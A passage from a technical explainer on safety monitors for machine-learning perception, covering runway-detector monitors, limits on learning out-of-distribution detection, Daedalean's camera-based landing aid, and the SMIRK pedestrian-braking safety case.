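They sort monitors by what they examine:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain, usually by applying fixed rules to data from other sensors.
- An OOD monitor looks for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are inputs unlike those the training distribution produces. The landing aid of the Swiss company Daedalean also contains an OOD detector.
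- An out-of-model-scope monitor examines the model's internal values or its output for signs that the answer is wrong.

The team built one monitor of each kind. Their ODD monitor, called the position monitor below, checks that the aircraft is inside a cone leading to the runway. The aircraft must be between about 150 metres and 5.6 kilometres away, no more than 4 degrees to either side, and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with further limits on its roll, pitch and yaw. The ODD also requires clear daylight and good weather, but the dataset doesn't record the weather, so the monitor couldn't check it.

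The OOD monitor, or image monitor, computes each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. The engineers fit a curve to the distribution of each property in the training images. The monitor rejects a new image if any of the four values falls in the extreme tail of that property's curve, for example the outermost 1%.

The out-of-model-scope monitor, or feature monitor, reads the numbers in the network's last layer before the output, for each runway the detector reports. Beforehand, the engineers collect these numbers for correct detections on the training images, group them into clusters, and record each number's range within each cluster. The monitor rejects a detection whose numbers don't fit the ranges of any cluster.

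The images come from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches, and the team used only the synthetic ones, generated with Google Earth Studio. The team discarded the 36% of the 12,212 training images that lay outside the cone. It then trained a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An output counts as an error if the detector misses the runway or reports one in the wrong place. A reported box is correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the area the two boxes cover together, so some errors are boxes that fit slightly too loosely.

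### Errors caught and good outputs rejected

Dario and colleagues use three measures, each a share of all images. The safety gain is the share where the detector was wrong and the monitor rejected its output, and the residual hazard is the share where the detector was wrong but the monitor accepted its output. The availability cost is the share where the detector was right but the monitor rejected its output. The last column of the table gives the error rate among accepted images, which follows from these three measures.

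| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Feature | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Position and feature | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the good outputs, and the images they accepted were only slightly safer than the full set. They rejected 41% of all images, and the errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, compared with the 8.2% expected from rejecting the same number at random. On their own, the position and image monitors did hardly better than chance. The feature monitor did better, since 38% of the outputs it rejected were wrong, nearly twice the share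 among all images.

Dario and colleagues consider the monitors complementary because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of the individual gains. This is weak evidence, because the gains of three monitors that rejected images at random would add up in much the same way. The researchers also conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

The position monitor still has a purpose despite its poor result, because it is meant to keep the detector within the conditions covered by the engineers' safety claim. In this test, however, accuracy differed little inside and outside those conditions. The detector erred on 20% of the images inside the cone and 22% of those outside it.

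### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, the team degraded the test images with fog, two kinds of blur, excess brightness and random pixel noise, each at three strengths. The position monitor could not respond to the degradation, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. The next table shows some of the results for the other two monitors, converted to shares of the wrong outputs and shares of the good outputs.

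| Images | Detector's error rate | Image monitor: wrong / good outputs rejected | Feature monitor: wrong / good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undegraded | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Weak noise | 32% | 100% / almost 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The image monitor caught every error on noisy images by rejecting practically every image. This is the right response to strong noise, but with weak noise the detector was still right two times out of three. Dario and colleagues accept the loss of these correct detections because such images should be rare in practice. Frosted blur is more worrying because at medium strength it nearly doubled the detector's error rate, yet the image monitor rejected about as many images as before, probably because this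 blur changes the four properties very little.

The feature monitor got worse as the noise increased. With strong noise, it rejected 46% of the good outputs but only 6% of the wrong ones. A likely reason is that it examines only the runways the detector reports, so it has nothing to reject when noise causes the detector to miss the runway altogether.

### Two scores for unfamiliar inputs

Most published OOD detectors are more elaborate than the image monitor and compute a score from the model itself. The simplest uses the model's confidence. A classifier computes a number f for each possible class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, give the score as the largest share:

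confidence = largest e^f / sum of e^f over all classes

Suppose a classifier for three kinds of traffic sign outputs 4, 1 and 0. Then e^f is 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the confidence is 54.6/58.3, or 94%. For an image with outputs 2, 1 and 1, the confidence is 58%. With a threshold of 80%, the monitor accepts the first image and rejects the second. Confidence depends only on the differences between the outputs, so −6, −9 and −10 also give 94%, even though such low outputs indicate little evidence for any class. A later variant, the energy score, avoids this by taking the logarithm of the sum of the e^f values, which is 4.1 for the outputs 4, 1 and 0 and −5.9 for the three negative ones.

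Other scores measure how far an image lies from the training images in feature space, where each image is a point whose coordinates are values from inside the network. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of such methods, describe one that fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and uses the Mahalanobis distance. If the features vary independently, this distance is

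d² = ((z₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((z₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + …

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the new image's features, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature within the class. The general formula also corrects for correlations. Suppose a class has means of 10 and 50 and standard deviations of 1 and 20. An image with features 14 and 50 is at distance 4. An image with features 10 and 70 is only at distance 1, although its second feature is 20 units off. The monitor computes the distance to each class and rejects the image if even the nearest class is too far away.

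Dario and colleagues would classify both as out-of-model-scope monitors, because an odd value inside the model may come from an unusual image or from a model error on an ordinary one.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A model can still be right about an unfamiliar image, because the distance grows with any unusual feature, including features that don't affect the answer. The runway detector was right on 71% of the images with strong fog, and a pedestrian detector trained in summer may recognise people in winter coats. For other unfamiliar inputs, the model has no right answer available. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose model has no class for dogs.

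Confidence and class-distance scores can both fail to reveal an error on a familiar-looking image because the model computes them from its learned features. If those features don't distinguish a post from a person, the post gets a high confidence and a short distance to the class "pedestrian".

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish three cases in which a traffic-sign detector in a European car may fail. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned the sign from the few training images that show it. The model may also fail to learn some other sign because the engineers chose training settings that gave the best overall score. A check of the car's location would deal with the Chinese sign, and an out-of-distribution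 monitor might flag the rare one. The third sign is inside the domain and resembles the training data, so only a monitor that responds to the model's errors could help.

For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing monitors on the model's actual errors instead of on how well they separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They report that confidence scores seem to do worse on this test. They also cite an earlier comparison in which several methods gave unsatisfactory results despite having done well in their original papers.

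### When a monitor can learn what is unfamiliar

Fang and colleagues ask whether any algorithm can learn to reject unfamiliar inputs if its training data contain only familiar ones. Let α be the unknown share of unfamiliar inputs in use. For a rule h, let R_in(h) be its error rate on familiar inputs and R_out(h) the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts. They call the problem learnable if one algorithm gets as close as desired to the best rule in its class, given enough examples, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. This requires that for every α

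min over h of [(1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)] = (1 − α) × min R_in + α × min R_out

The left side uses the best single rule for all inputs, while the right side may use one rule for familiar inputs and another for unfamiliar ones. The two sides are equal only if a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the best result on both kinds of input.

The condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose hazy images make up 10% of the familiar inputs and 40% of the unfamiliar ones, and the rule only accepts or rejects. Accepting everything makes R_in zero and rejecting everything makes R_out zero, so the right side is zero. But a single rule has to treat all hazy images alike, so it errs on at least 0.4α of all inputs if it accepts them and at least 0.1(1 − α) if it rejects them. Rejecting them is better only if α is above 20%, and the training data contain no information about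 α or the 40%. Fang and colleagues prove that if any pair of distributions is possible, the problem is therefore not learnable with any class of rules that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting.

They also prove an impossibility result for inputs that don't overlap. It applies to classes with a finite VC dimension, which include ordinary neural networks, provided that each input is rejected by some rule and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that a richer class does not solve the problem, even if the learner may use any rule at all and take as many examples as it needs for the distribution at hand.

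In a simplified version of one of Garov and Chaudhuri's examples, the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000. One is unfamiliar, and the other 999 are familiar and equally common. After 499 familiar examples, at least 501 numbers have not appeared, including the unfamiliar one. A monitor that rejects all the unseen numbers rejects at least half of the familiar inputs, and one that accepts them all accepts the unfamiliar input every time. More examples would help here, but the same problem returns with a larger range of numbers. For continuous inputs, Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α), where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. If 10% are unfamiliar, that limit is 9%, while a monitor that accepts everything has an error rate of 10%.

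Learning becomes possible if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The monitor can then accept whatever lies within τ of a training example. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as the examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also fit into a region of known size, the engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need, though the number may be enormous. A ball of radius τ fits inside a cube of width 2τ, so covering a cube of width 10τ takes at least 5^d balls when there are d features. That means at least 625 examples for four features, like those of the image monitor, and more than 10^69 for 100 features.

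Garov and Chaudhuri give two other learnable cases without a gap. In one, the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs have a probability density that changes no faster than a known rate. In the other, the familiar inputs have a density and form a convex region, so any input between two familiar ones is also familiar. Fang and colleagues show that a large enough network can learn to separate familiar and unfamiliar inputs that don't overlap if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this result is of little practical help.

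These are worst-case results. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that OOD detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have favourable properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Handwritten digits, for example, are far from photographs of textures. But fog on an approach thickens gradually, so there is no gap between the haziest familiar image and the clearest unfamiliar one.

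To work well, a monitor that checks for errors instead of unfamiliar inputs needs information that the detector lacks or fails to use, because a monitor that identified every wrong yes-or-no answer could also correct those answers. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare the detector's output with lidar measurements or a second camera's view.

### Errors that both the detector and the monitor miss

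According to Hodge and colleagues, a safety case must include evidence that the assumptions made during design still hold in operation, along with a plan for responding to alarms. How much a monitor reduces the risk depends on the errors that it misses:

rate of undetected errors = detector's error rate × share of those errors that the monitor misses

The equation is exact only if both factors refer to the same conditions and the monitor's miss rate is measured on the detector's own errors in those conditions. A monitor that recognises 99% of the images in an OOD benchmark may still miss most of the detector's errors.

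Such errors are hard to collect if the detector is good. By the zero-failure rule, engineers must test a monitor on about 300 errors, with no misses, to show that it misses fewer than 1%. If the detector errs on one image in 10,000, finding 300 errors takes about three million labelled images. Engineers also need to know which errors are dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues point out that mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change what a car does, and that missing an obstacle matters only at certain speeds and distances.

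The feature monitor's results show that using a miss rate measured under other conditions can underestimate the undetected error rate. On undegraded images, the monitor missed 80% of the detector's errors. With strong noise, the detector's error rate was 81.6%, so treating the detector's and monitor's failures as independent gives an undetected error rate of 65%. The measured rate was 77%. The monitor caught fewer than 5 errors per 100 images instead of the predicted 16 or so, because the noise that caused the detector's errors also affected the features that the monitor uses.

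The mistake matters much more when failures are rare. Suppose a detector errs on one image in 1,000, and its monitor missed 1% of the errors in tests. If the failures were independent, one image in 100,000 would contain an undetected error. But suppose half of the detector's errors occur when low sun shines on a wet runway, a condition missing from the monitor's tests, and the monitor misses 80% of those. The true rate of undetected errors is then about one image in 2,500, forty times higher.

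A monitor that doesn't depend on the detector's features reduces this problem, as the image monitor did with noise. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out unusual images first and using the feature monitor only on the rest. But the image monitor still uses the same camera as the detector, and neither monitor caught frosted blur.

Catching an error helps only if the system can do something safer than use the output. Ferreira and colleagues find that most research on monitors covers how to detect errors but not how to respond to them. The usual responses are to switch to a simpler controller, hand over to a person or brake. A simple controller that works without learned perception is often hard to design, a person may not react in time, and sudden braking can be dangerous on a motorway. An aircraft can break off its approach, but at the near end of the cone, 150 metres from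 the runway, an airliner has about two seconds before it reaches the runway. The fallback must also be safe enough to use often, because with all three monitors running, the system rejected 41% of the undegraded images.

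## A camera-based landing aid examined by aviation regulators

Daedalean's landing aid does a similar job to the runway detector in the last section, but it has been tested in a real aircraft, while that detector was a research model that nobody had flown. The company has also opened much of its development to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes the system, its flight tests and the argument for its performance. Daedalean wrote the report under contract to the FAA, so its judgements are the developer's, not FAA policy. The FAA made it public in May 2022, according to a company press release carried by AVweb (2022).

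### From a camera image to a glide path

The Visual Landing System guides small aircraft towards a runway in clear daylight. It takes six images per second from a single forward-facing camera. A neural network finds the runway, and a second network examines a crop of 128 by 128 pixels around it. The second network outputs six numbers that describe features of the runway's outline, such as the point where its two sides would meet if extended. Conventional software converts these numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation. A Kalman filter then smooths the result by combining successive noisy measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves. The pilot or autopilot receives the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its deviation from the intended glide path, with an uncertainty and a validity flag for each value.

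A single camera cannot distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one far away, so the system looks up the runway's width in a database. If the database entry is 5% too small, the computed distance and height are also 5% too small, although the angle of descent is still correct.

The operational design domain is narrow. The aircraft must be between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles from the runway (about 560 metres to 3.7 kilometres), on a descent angle of 2.5 to 8 degrees and within 5 degrees of the centreline. The sun must be more than 5 degrees above the horizon, and visibility must be at least 4 kilometres. The runway needs a hard surface, visible markings and an entry in the database. The domain includes all seasons.

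Balduzzi and colleagues consider two uses within these limits. In the first, a display advises a pilot, who can also look out of the window. In the second, the system steers the aircraft through its autopilot with no human involved. They analyse the second use only as an example, but comparing the two shows how much the consequences of a failure depend on who can notice it.

| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Full autonomy |
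|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, no warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, no warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |

The middle column is based on the assumption that the pilot will notice any wrong guidance and correct the approach. Full autonomy removes this check, so the guidance and monitoring functions move from development assurance level C to level A, the strictest in aviation.

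### Two flights in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with the camera under its right wing flew eighteen approaches over two flights, plus a final landing on each flight. Two FAA staff were invited aboard to observe. The engineers had no reference more precise than GPS, so they compared the system's output with GPS positions, to which they assigned an uncertainty of 10 metres.

The first approach was to a runway used in 25 of the training approaches. The system engaged at 1.9 nautical miles and mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track. On two other approaches to that runway, the pilot made sharp, random turns and the system lost the runway for a few seconds. The onboard computer could run the first network at most once every 1.4 seconds, and the engineers expect faster hardware to make such losses very unlikely.

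The seven approaches at Vero Beach tested the system on two runways that were absent from the training data. Five went well, including some with the sun in the camera's view. In the other two, the system also detected a parallel runway and failed to settle on the right one. Its estimated uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance. That is safe when a pilot is flying, but it left the system unavailable on two of the seven approaches. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like the ends of a runway.

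Two problems on the second flight were harder to notice. At Vero Beach, a slightly wrong width in the database made the system underestimate distance and height, and no monitor was in place to detect this. Later approaches continued during and after sunset, outside the permitted conditions, and the system kept giving guidance. The guidance was still useful, but the out-of-distribution detector was off that day because it was unfinished. At the final landing the system did not engage, although the FAA pilots could still see the runway.

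Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. Their explanations are plausible, but the flights give little statistical evidence. Even eighteen faultless approaches would show only that the failure rate for similar approaches in Florida is below about 15%, at 95% confidence. The engineers have to rely on recorded images for any stronger evidence.

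### Learning assurance

Aviation engineers normally justify software by tracing every requirement to lines of code and then to tests. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions of parameters that nobody can review this way. Learning assurance addresses this by checking the data, the training and the evaluation. Daedalean developed the idea with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in two projects. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the second, which ran from 2020 to 2021.

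Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements on the way down and the matching tests on the way up. The joint projects add a second dip for the learned part, which gives a W:

1. Turn the system's requirements into requirements on the data, such as the range of distances and the permitted contrast of the images.
2. Collect and label separate datasets for training, validation and testing.
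3. Choose the error measures, their target values and the candidate networks before training starts.
4. Train networks and compare them on the validation data.
5. Evaluate the chosen network once on the test data and study its failures.
6. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Repeat the evaluation there, because the conversion may have changed the network's behaviour.
8. Check independently that the engineers used the data properly and that the data match the requirements.

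The developers must not see the test data until the fifth step. Ideally, a different team builds the test set from the written requirements alone, which also shows whether the requirements are clear enough for others to follow.

Balduzzi and colleagues did not complete this process for the landing aid. They used validation data instead of collecting a test set, because the system was still being designed and a suitable test set would have taken too much time and money. They had about 200,000 labelled real images and 30,000 synthetic ones from a rendering program. They trained on about 85% of these and put roughly 2,000 images into each of six validation sets.

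### A guarantee about the claimed uncertainty

The performance argument concerns the second network, which consists of four networks with the same design and different random starting values. Each outputs an estimate and a variance for each of the six numbers. For each number, the system averages the four estimates and calculates the total variance by adding the average of the four variances to the variance of the estimates around their mean. For example, if the networks estimate an angle at 10, 10, 11 and 11 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the combined estimate is 10.5 degrees with a variance of 1 + 0.25, or a standard deviation of about 1.1 degrees.

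The engineers then divide each actual error by the estimated standard deviation. If the estimates are accurate and the errors follow a normal distribution, these normalised errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On the validation images, their standard deviations were between 0.51 and 0.73, so the estimated uncertainty was mostly higher than necessary. This surprised Balduzzi and colleagues because the outputs of four similar networks usually differ too little, and they suggest that training may be unstable. Overestimating uncertainty makes guidance less available, because the system withholds it when uncertainty is high.

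To turn these measurements into a guarantee, they assume that the normalised errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ below 5. The measured mean of n independent errors then differs from the true mean by at most

margin = 5.76 × σ / √n

The factor 5.76 comes from dividing a total allowed failure probability of one in ten million among twelve bounds. For a million images and σ = 5, the margin is 0.029. A similar calculation bounds the standard deviation. For the number that locates the near end of the runway, the guarantee puts the true mean between −0.139 and −0.082 and the true standard deviation between 0.581 and 0.863. If the errors are normally distributed, an error of more than three claimed standard deviations would occur in at most about one image in 1,700.

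This guarantee covers the accuracy of the system's uncertainty estimates but does not limit the size of its errors. A network with huge errors could meet it by reporting huge uncertainties, but would then rarely be available.

The calculation also relies on a hypothetical test of a million images, which Balduzzi and colleagues "optimistically" assume would give the same results as the validation set. They estimate that collecting these images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that labeling them would take twenty people about six weeks. With 12,000 images, roughly the number in all six validation sets combined, the margin on the mean would be 0.26 instead of 0.029.

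The errors followed a normal distribution fairly well near the middle but departed from it at the extremes, which determine how often large errors occur. The figure of one in 1,700 assumes normal errors, so it has much weaker support than the bounds on the mean and standard deviation.

Hoeffding's bound would avoid the assumption of normality, but it requires the size of each error to have a known limit, as when answers are scored only as right or wrong. Bounds derived from the network's design and training need no separate test set, but they are very loose. In one example that Balduzzi and colleagues cite, such a bound guarantees an accuracy of just over 5% on ImageNet for a network with a measured accuracy of 65%. They therefore recommend basing the guarantee on a large evaluation set and using the looser bounds only to look for overfitting.

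### How many independent images are there?

The margin is also valid only if the images are independent, and consecutive frames are not. At six images per second, an approach of about 90 seconds supplies 540 images, so a million images come from about 1,850 approaches. If all the errors within an approach were identical, only the number of approaches would matter, and the margin would grow from 0.029 to 0.67. The true margin lies between these values and depends on how long an error persists. A camera taking 30 images per second would collect a million in nine hours of flight, but this would not help much because, as the report notes, the images would be less diverse.

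How long errors last also determines how well the Kalman filter handles them. If one image in 1,700 had an error of more than three claimed standard deviations, such an error would occur on average once in about three approaches. If the errors were independent, each would last a sixth of a second and the filter would largely smooth it out. If they lasted for whole approaches, only one approach in 1,700 would be affected, but the filter would follow the error throughout.

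### From a dataset to a claim about flight

Even with a million independent images, the guarantee would hold only for the distribution they were drawn from. To apply it to flight, the engineers must also assume that the dataset represents the landings for which people will use the system. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that any such guarantee needs "explicit and strong assumptions about the input data space". No statistical formula provides this assumption, and the failure probability of one in ten million doesn't include the chance that it is false.

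Their own calculation shows how easily it can fail. They left one runway out of the validation data because the errors there were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data, and would have skewed the later analysis. The guarantee therefore covers runways like the ones that remained. Suppose 5% of landings are at runways where the normalised error averages 3, and the average elsewhere is 0. The mean over all landings is then 0.15, about five times the margin.

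An example of the training metrics in the report shows how much the choice of runway matters. After 275 passes through the training data, the engineers measured the errors in locating the runway's near end in the image. If the claimed uncertainties were accurate, about 68% of the errors would lie within one claimed standard deviation.

| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95% of errors below (pixels) | Within one claimed standard deviation |
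|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| Real, from the training approaches | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| New approaches, Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| New approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approaches, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error was more than ten times as large on runways absent from training as on new images from the training approaches, and the networks were also much too confident on the unfamiliar runways. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the model memorised some aspects of the training runways and needs further development before it works well on others. Errors were smallest on the synthetic images, so testing on those alone would have been misleading.

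### What could show that the data are representative

Data are complete if they include examples from every part of the operational design domain, and representative if those examples are also in the right proportions. Engineers can partly check completeness by dividing each operating parameter into intervals and counting the combinations that contain data. When three position parameters were divided into ten intervals each, about 700 of the 1,000 combinations contained images. Many of the empty combinations were dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach far to one side.

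This check becomes impractical as parameters are added. The six parameters for the aircraft's position and orientation already give a million combinations. The engineers had about 230,000 images, which could cover less than a quarter of these combinations, even ignoring weather, season and the position of the sun. The report also lists other gaps in the data, such as too little bad weather, no runways wider than 50 metres and no deserts. The stated operating limits don't exclude deserts or wide runways, so the engineers would have to collect more data or narrow the limits.

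Setting the proportions requires an estimate of how often each condition occurs in flight. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a production system would need this estimate, but they do not attempt it. Traffic records could show how often small aircraft use each runway, and weather records could show how often they land in haze. It is harder to list everything in an image that might affect a network, such as a new pattern of tyre marks.

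Engineers can also examine which parts of the image the network uses. Blurring the runway generally increased the errors much more than blurring everything around it, and the network was most sensitive to the runway's edges, its corners and the horizon. This supports the claim that the network would work elsewhere, because runways everywhere have much the same shape and their markings follow common standards. The report warns that such tests provide no certainty, and the large errors on unfamiliar runways show that a network may use the right part of the image and still be wrong.

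The system works only with runways in its database, so the engineers could better justify their choice of test runways by drawing them at random from that list. If the system met its requirements on 59 randomly chosen runways, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it would fail on fewer than 5% of the runways in the list, in the conditions tested. The report describes no such draw. Daedalean's images come from 14 airports, and even if all 14 had been randomly chosen test sites and the system had failed at none of them, the bound would be about 19%. Another thousand images from the same airport would barely lower that bound.

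### Rejecting false runways

The system checks for unsuitable inputs in two ways. Conventional software checks that the aircraft's rough position and the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness are within permitted ranges, much like the position and image monitors in the previous section. The system also rejects a crop if the four networks' combined variance is too high.

The engineers tested the second check on crops that the first network had wrongly reported as runways during flights. At the chosen threshold, the report gives a recall of 96.4% and a precision of 98.6%. Recall here must mean the share of genuine runway images that the check accepts, since it rises when the threshold is relaxed. The check therefore rejected 3.6% of the genuine runways, and 1.4% of the crops it accepted were false. A looser threshold accepted 99.1% of the genuine runways, but 12.4% of the accepted crops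 were then false. The 1.4% and 12.4% figures depend on how many false crops the test contained, so they would differ in flight. The rejected genuine runways shown as examples were very distant, very close or hard to see.

This is good evidence that the check can recognise a crop without a runway, but little evidence that it can detect the networks' errors on a real runway. The table above suggests that such errors are harder to detect, because the check relies on the networks' uncertainty estimates, which tended to be too low on unfamiliar runways. Testing the check on the networks' own large errors, as Ferreira and colleagues recommend for monitors in general, would show how many it catches.

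A pilot can also check the output on the display, which draws the estimated runway edges over the camera image. If these edges match the real runway, the computed position is right regardless of how the network arrived at it, unless the database has the wrong runway width, as on the second flight.

### The fault tree

A fault tree starts with a dangerous event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Wrong guidance without a warning occurs only if the system gives wrong guidance and the function that should warn the pilot also fails. In Balduzzi and colleagues' tree, the causes of wrong guidance include locking on to the wrong runway or to something that is not a runway, a wrong width in the database, and extrapolating the runway's position for too long after losing sight of it.

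The published trees contain no probabilities, so the guarantee from the million assumed images does not give the risk of a landing. To calculate that risk, the engineers would have to convert errors per image into wrong guidance per approach, which requires knowing how long errors last and how the filter handles them. They would also have to measure how often the warning fails when the guidance is wrong. As with the runway monitors, they could not just multiply two separately measured failure rates, because a check that uses the networks' own uncertainty is unlikely to be independent of the networks' errors.

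Image tests cannot cover some branches. If the database gives the wrong width, the camera image is normal and the networks may work perfectly, so only another source of position, such as GPS, could reveal the mistake. Balduzzi and colleagues say a fully autonomous aircraft needs this kind of independent cross-check, because undetected wrong guidance could cause it to fly into the ground.

### Certification rules

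The work with Daedalean helped EASA write its first guidance on machine learning, which it opened for consultation in April 2021. That guidance covers only systems that assist a human and uses the landing aid as an example. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, to respond to the requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal starts with the areas of aviation that the Act names and is meant to be extendable to others later.

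Industry standards have also taken time. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. In April 2021 the committee published an assessment of where existing standards fall short. At that time, it expected to publish a standard for developing and certifying AI systems by the end of 2022.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) still states that existing certification standards may not be adequate for AI. The FAA-sponsored study examines a hypothetical system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. It bases the safety argument on three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to approval for unconventional software. Roughly, the specified behaviour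 must be what users need, the system must carry it out under foreseeable conditions, and nothing else in the system may cause unacceptable harm. The second property again depends on engineers describing the foreseeable conditions correctly. Like the 2021 report, the study is not FAA policy.

Daedalean first pursued an approved product for a different function, detecting other aircraft. In December 2021 its partner Avidyne, an avionics manufacturer, applied to certify PilotEye, which uses Daedalean's neural networks for this task. According to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, Avidyne applied to the FAA, with EASA reviewing the application in parallel. PilotEye gives the pilot additional information about nearby traffic on an existing display, so it is comparable to the landing aid's advisory use, not to an autopilot that lands the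 aircraft by itself.

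## The safety case of a pedestrian emergency brake

Balduzzi and colleagues did not finish several of the steps between their image tests and a safe landing. A Swedish research project has published every step for a much simpler system, SMIRK, which brakes a car that is about to hit a pedestrian. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe the system and its safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and they have made the code, images and test reports public. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle.

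### How SMIRK decides to brake

The operational design domain is deliberately minimal. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between open fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The system works as follows:

1. A radar detects an object ahead, and software calculates the time to collision.
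2. If this is below four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. The network is a small version of YOLOv5, like the runway detector that Dario and colleagues monitored.
3. If it finds one, an OOD check compares that part of the image with the training data.
4. Simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

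The OOD check uses the method that Czarnecki and Salay mention and rejects images that a network reconstructs badly. When it rejects a detection, the car does not brake, and SMIRK ignores the object from then on. A wrong rejection is therefore a safety problem as well as a loss of availability.

Borg and colleagues chose this design after comparing two hazards. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but cannot prevent SMIRK from braking for no reason, and that sudden stop can be fatal. Preferring a missed pedestrian to a false alarm makes sense only if the driver is watching the road.

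### From the top claim to the evidence

The safety case follows a method called AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed it at the University of York and describe it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It has six stages: set the scope, write safety requirements for the learned component, prepare the data, train the model, verify it on data not used in training, and test it in the complete system. This process resembles aviation's learning assurance. The stages produce 34 documents and pieces of evidence, including arguments that the evidence is sufficient. Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams (Retouniotis, 2025), in which each claim branches into smaller claims until it reaches evidence.

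The top claim in SMIRK's safety case is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements throughout the operational design domain. These requirements come from the requirement that the whole system brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" requires the component to identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is below four seconds, and the "only if" requires it to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The engineers set numerical limits, such as missing at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and support them with test results. Other branches of the argument cover the data, the training and the integration into the car.

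The argument also assumes that these requirements are the right ones. A hazard workshop and a formal inspection of the requirements support this assumption, but the limits don't come from a calculation of how many collisions they would allow. The 93% accuracy requirement, for instance, comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, although Borg and colleagues checked in tests that it suited SMIRK.

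### Test results

The simulator has eight human figures. Borg and colleagues used three for development, two for the developers' own tests and three for the final verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Each figure went through the same 616 scripted scenarios, with different speeds, directions and distances. Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran the verification on 208,884 images, some of which showed cubes or pyramids instead of people.

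| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With OOD check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
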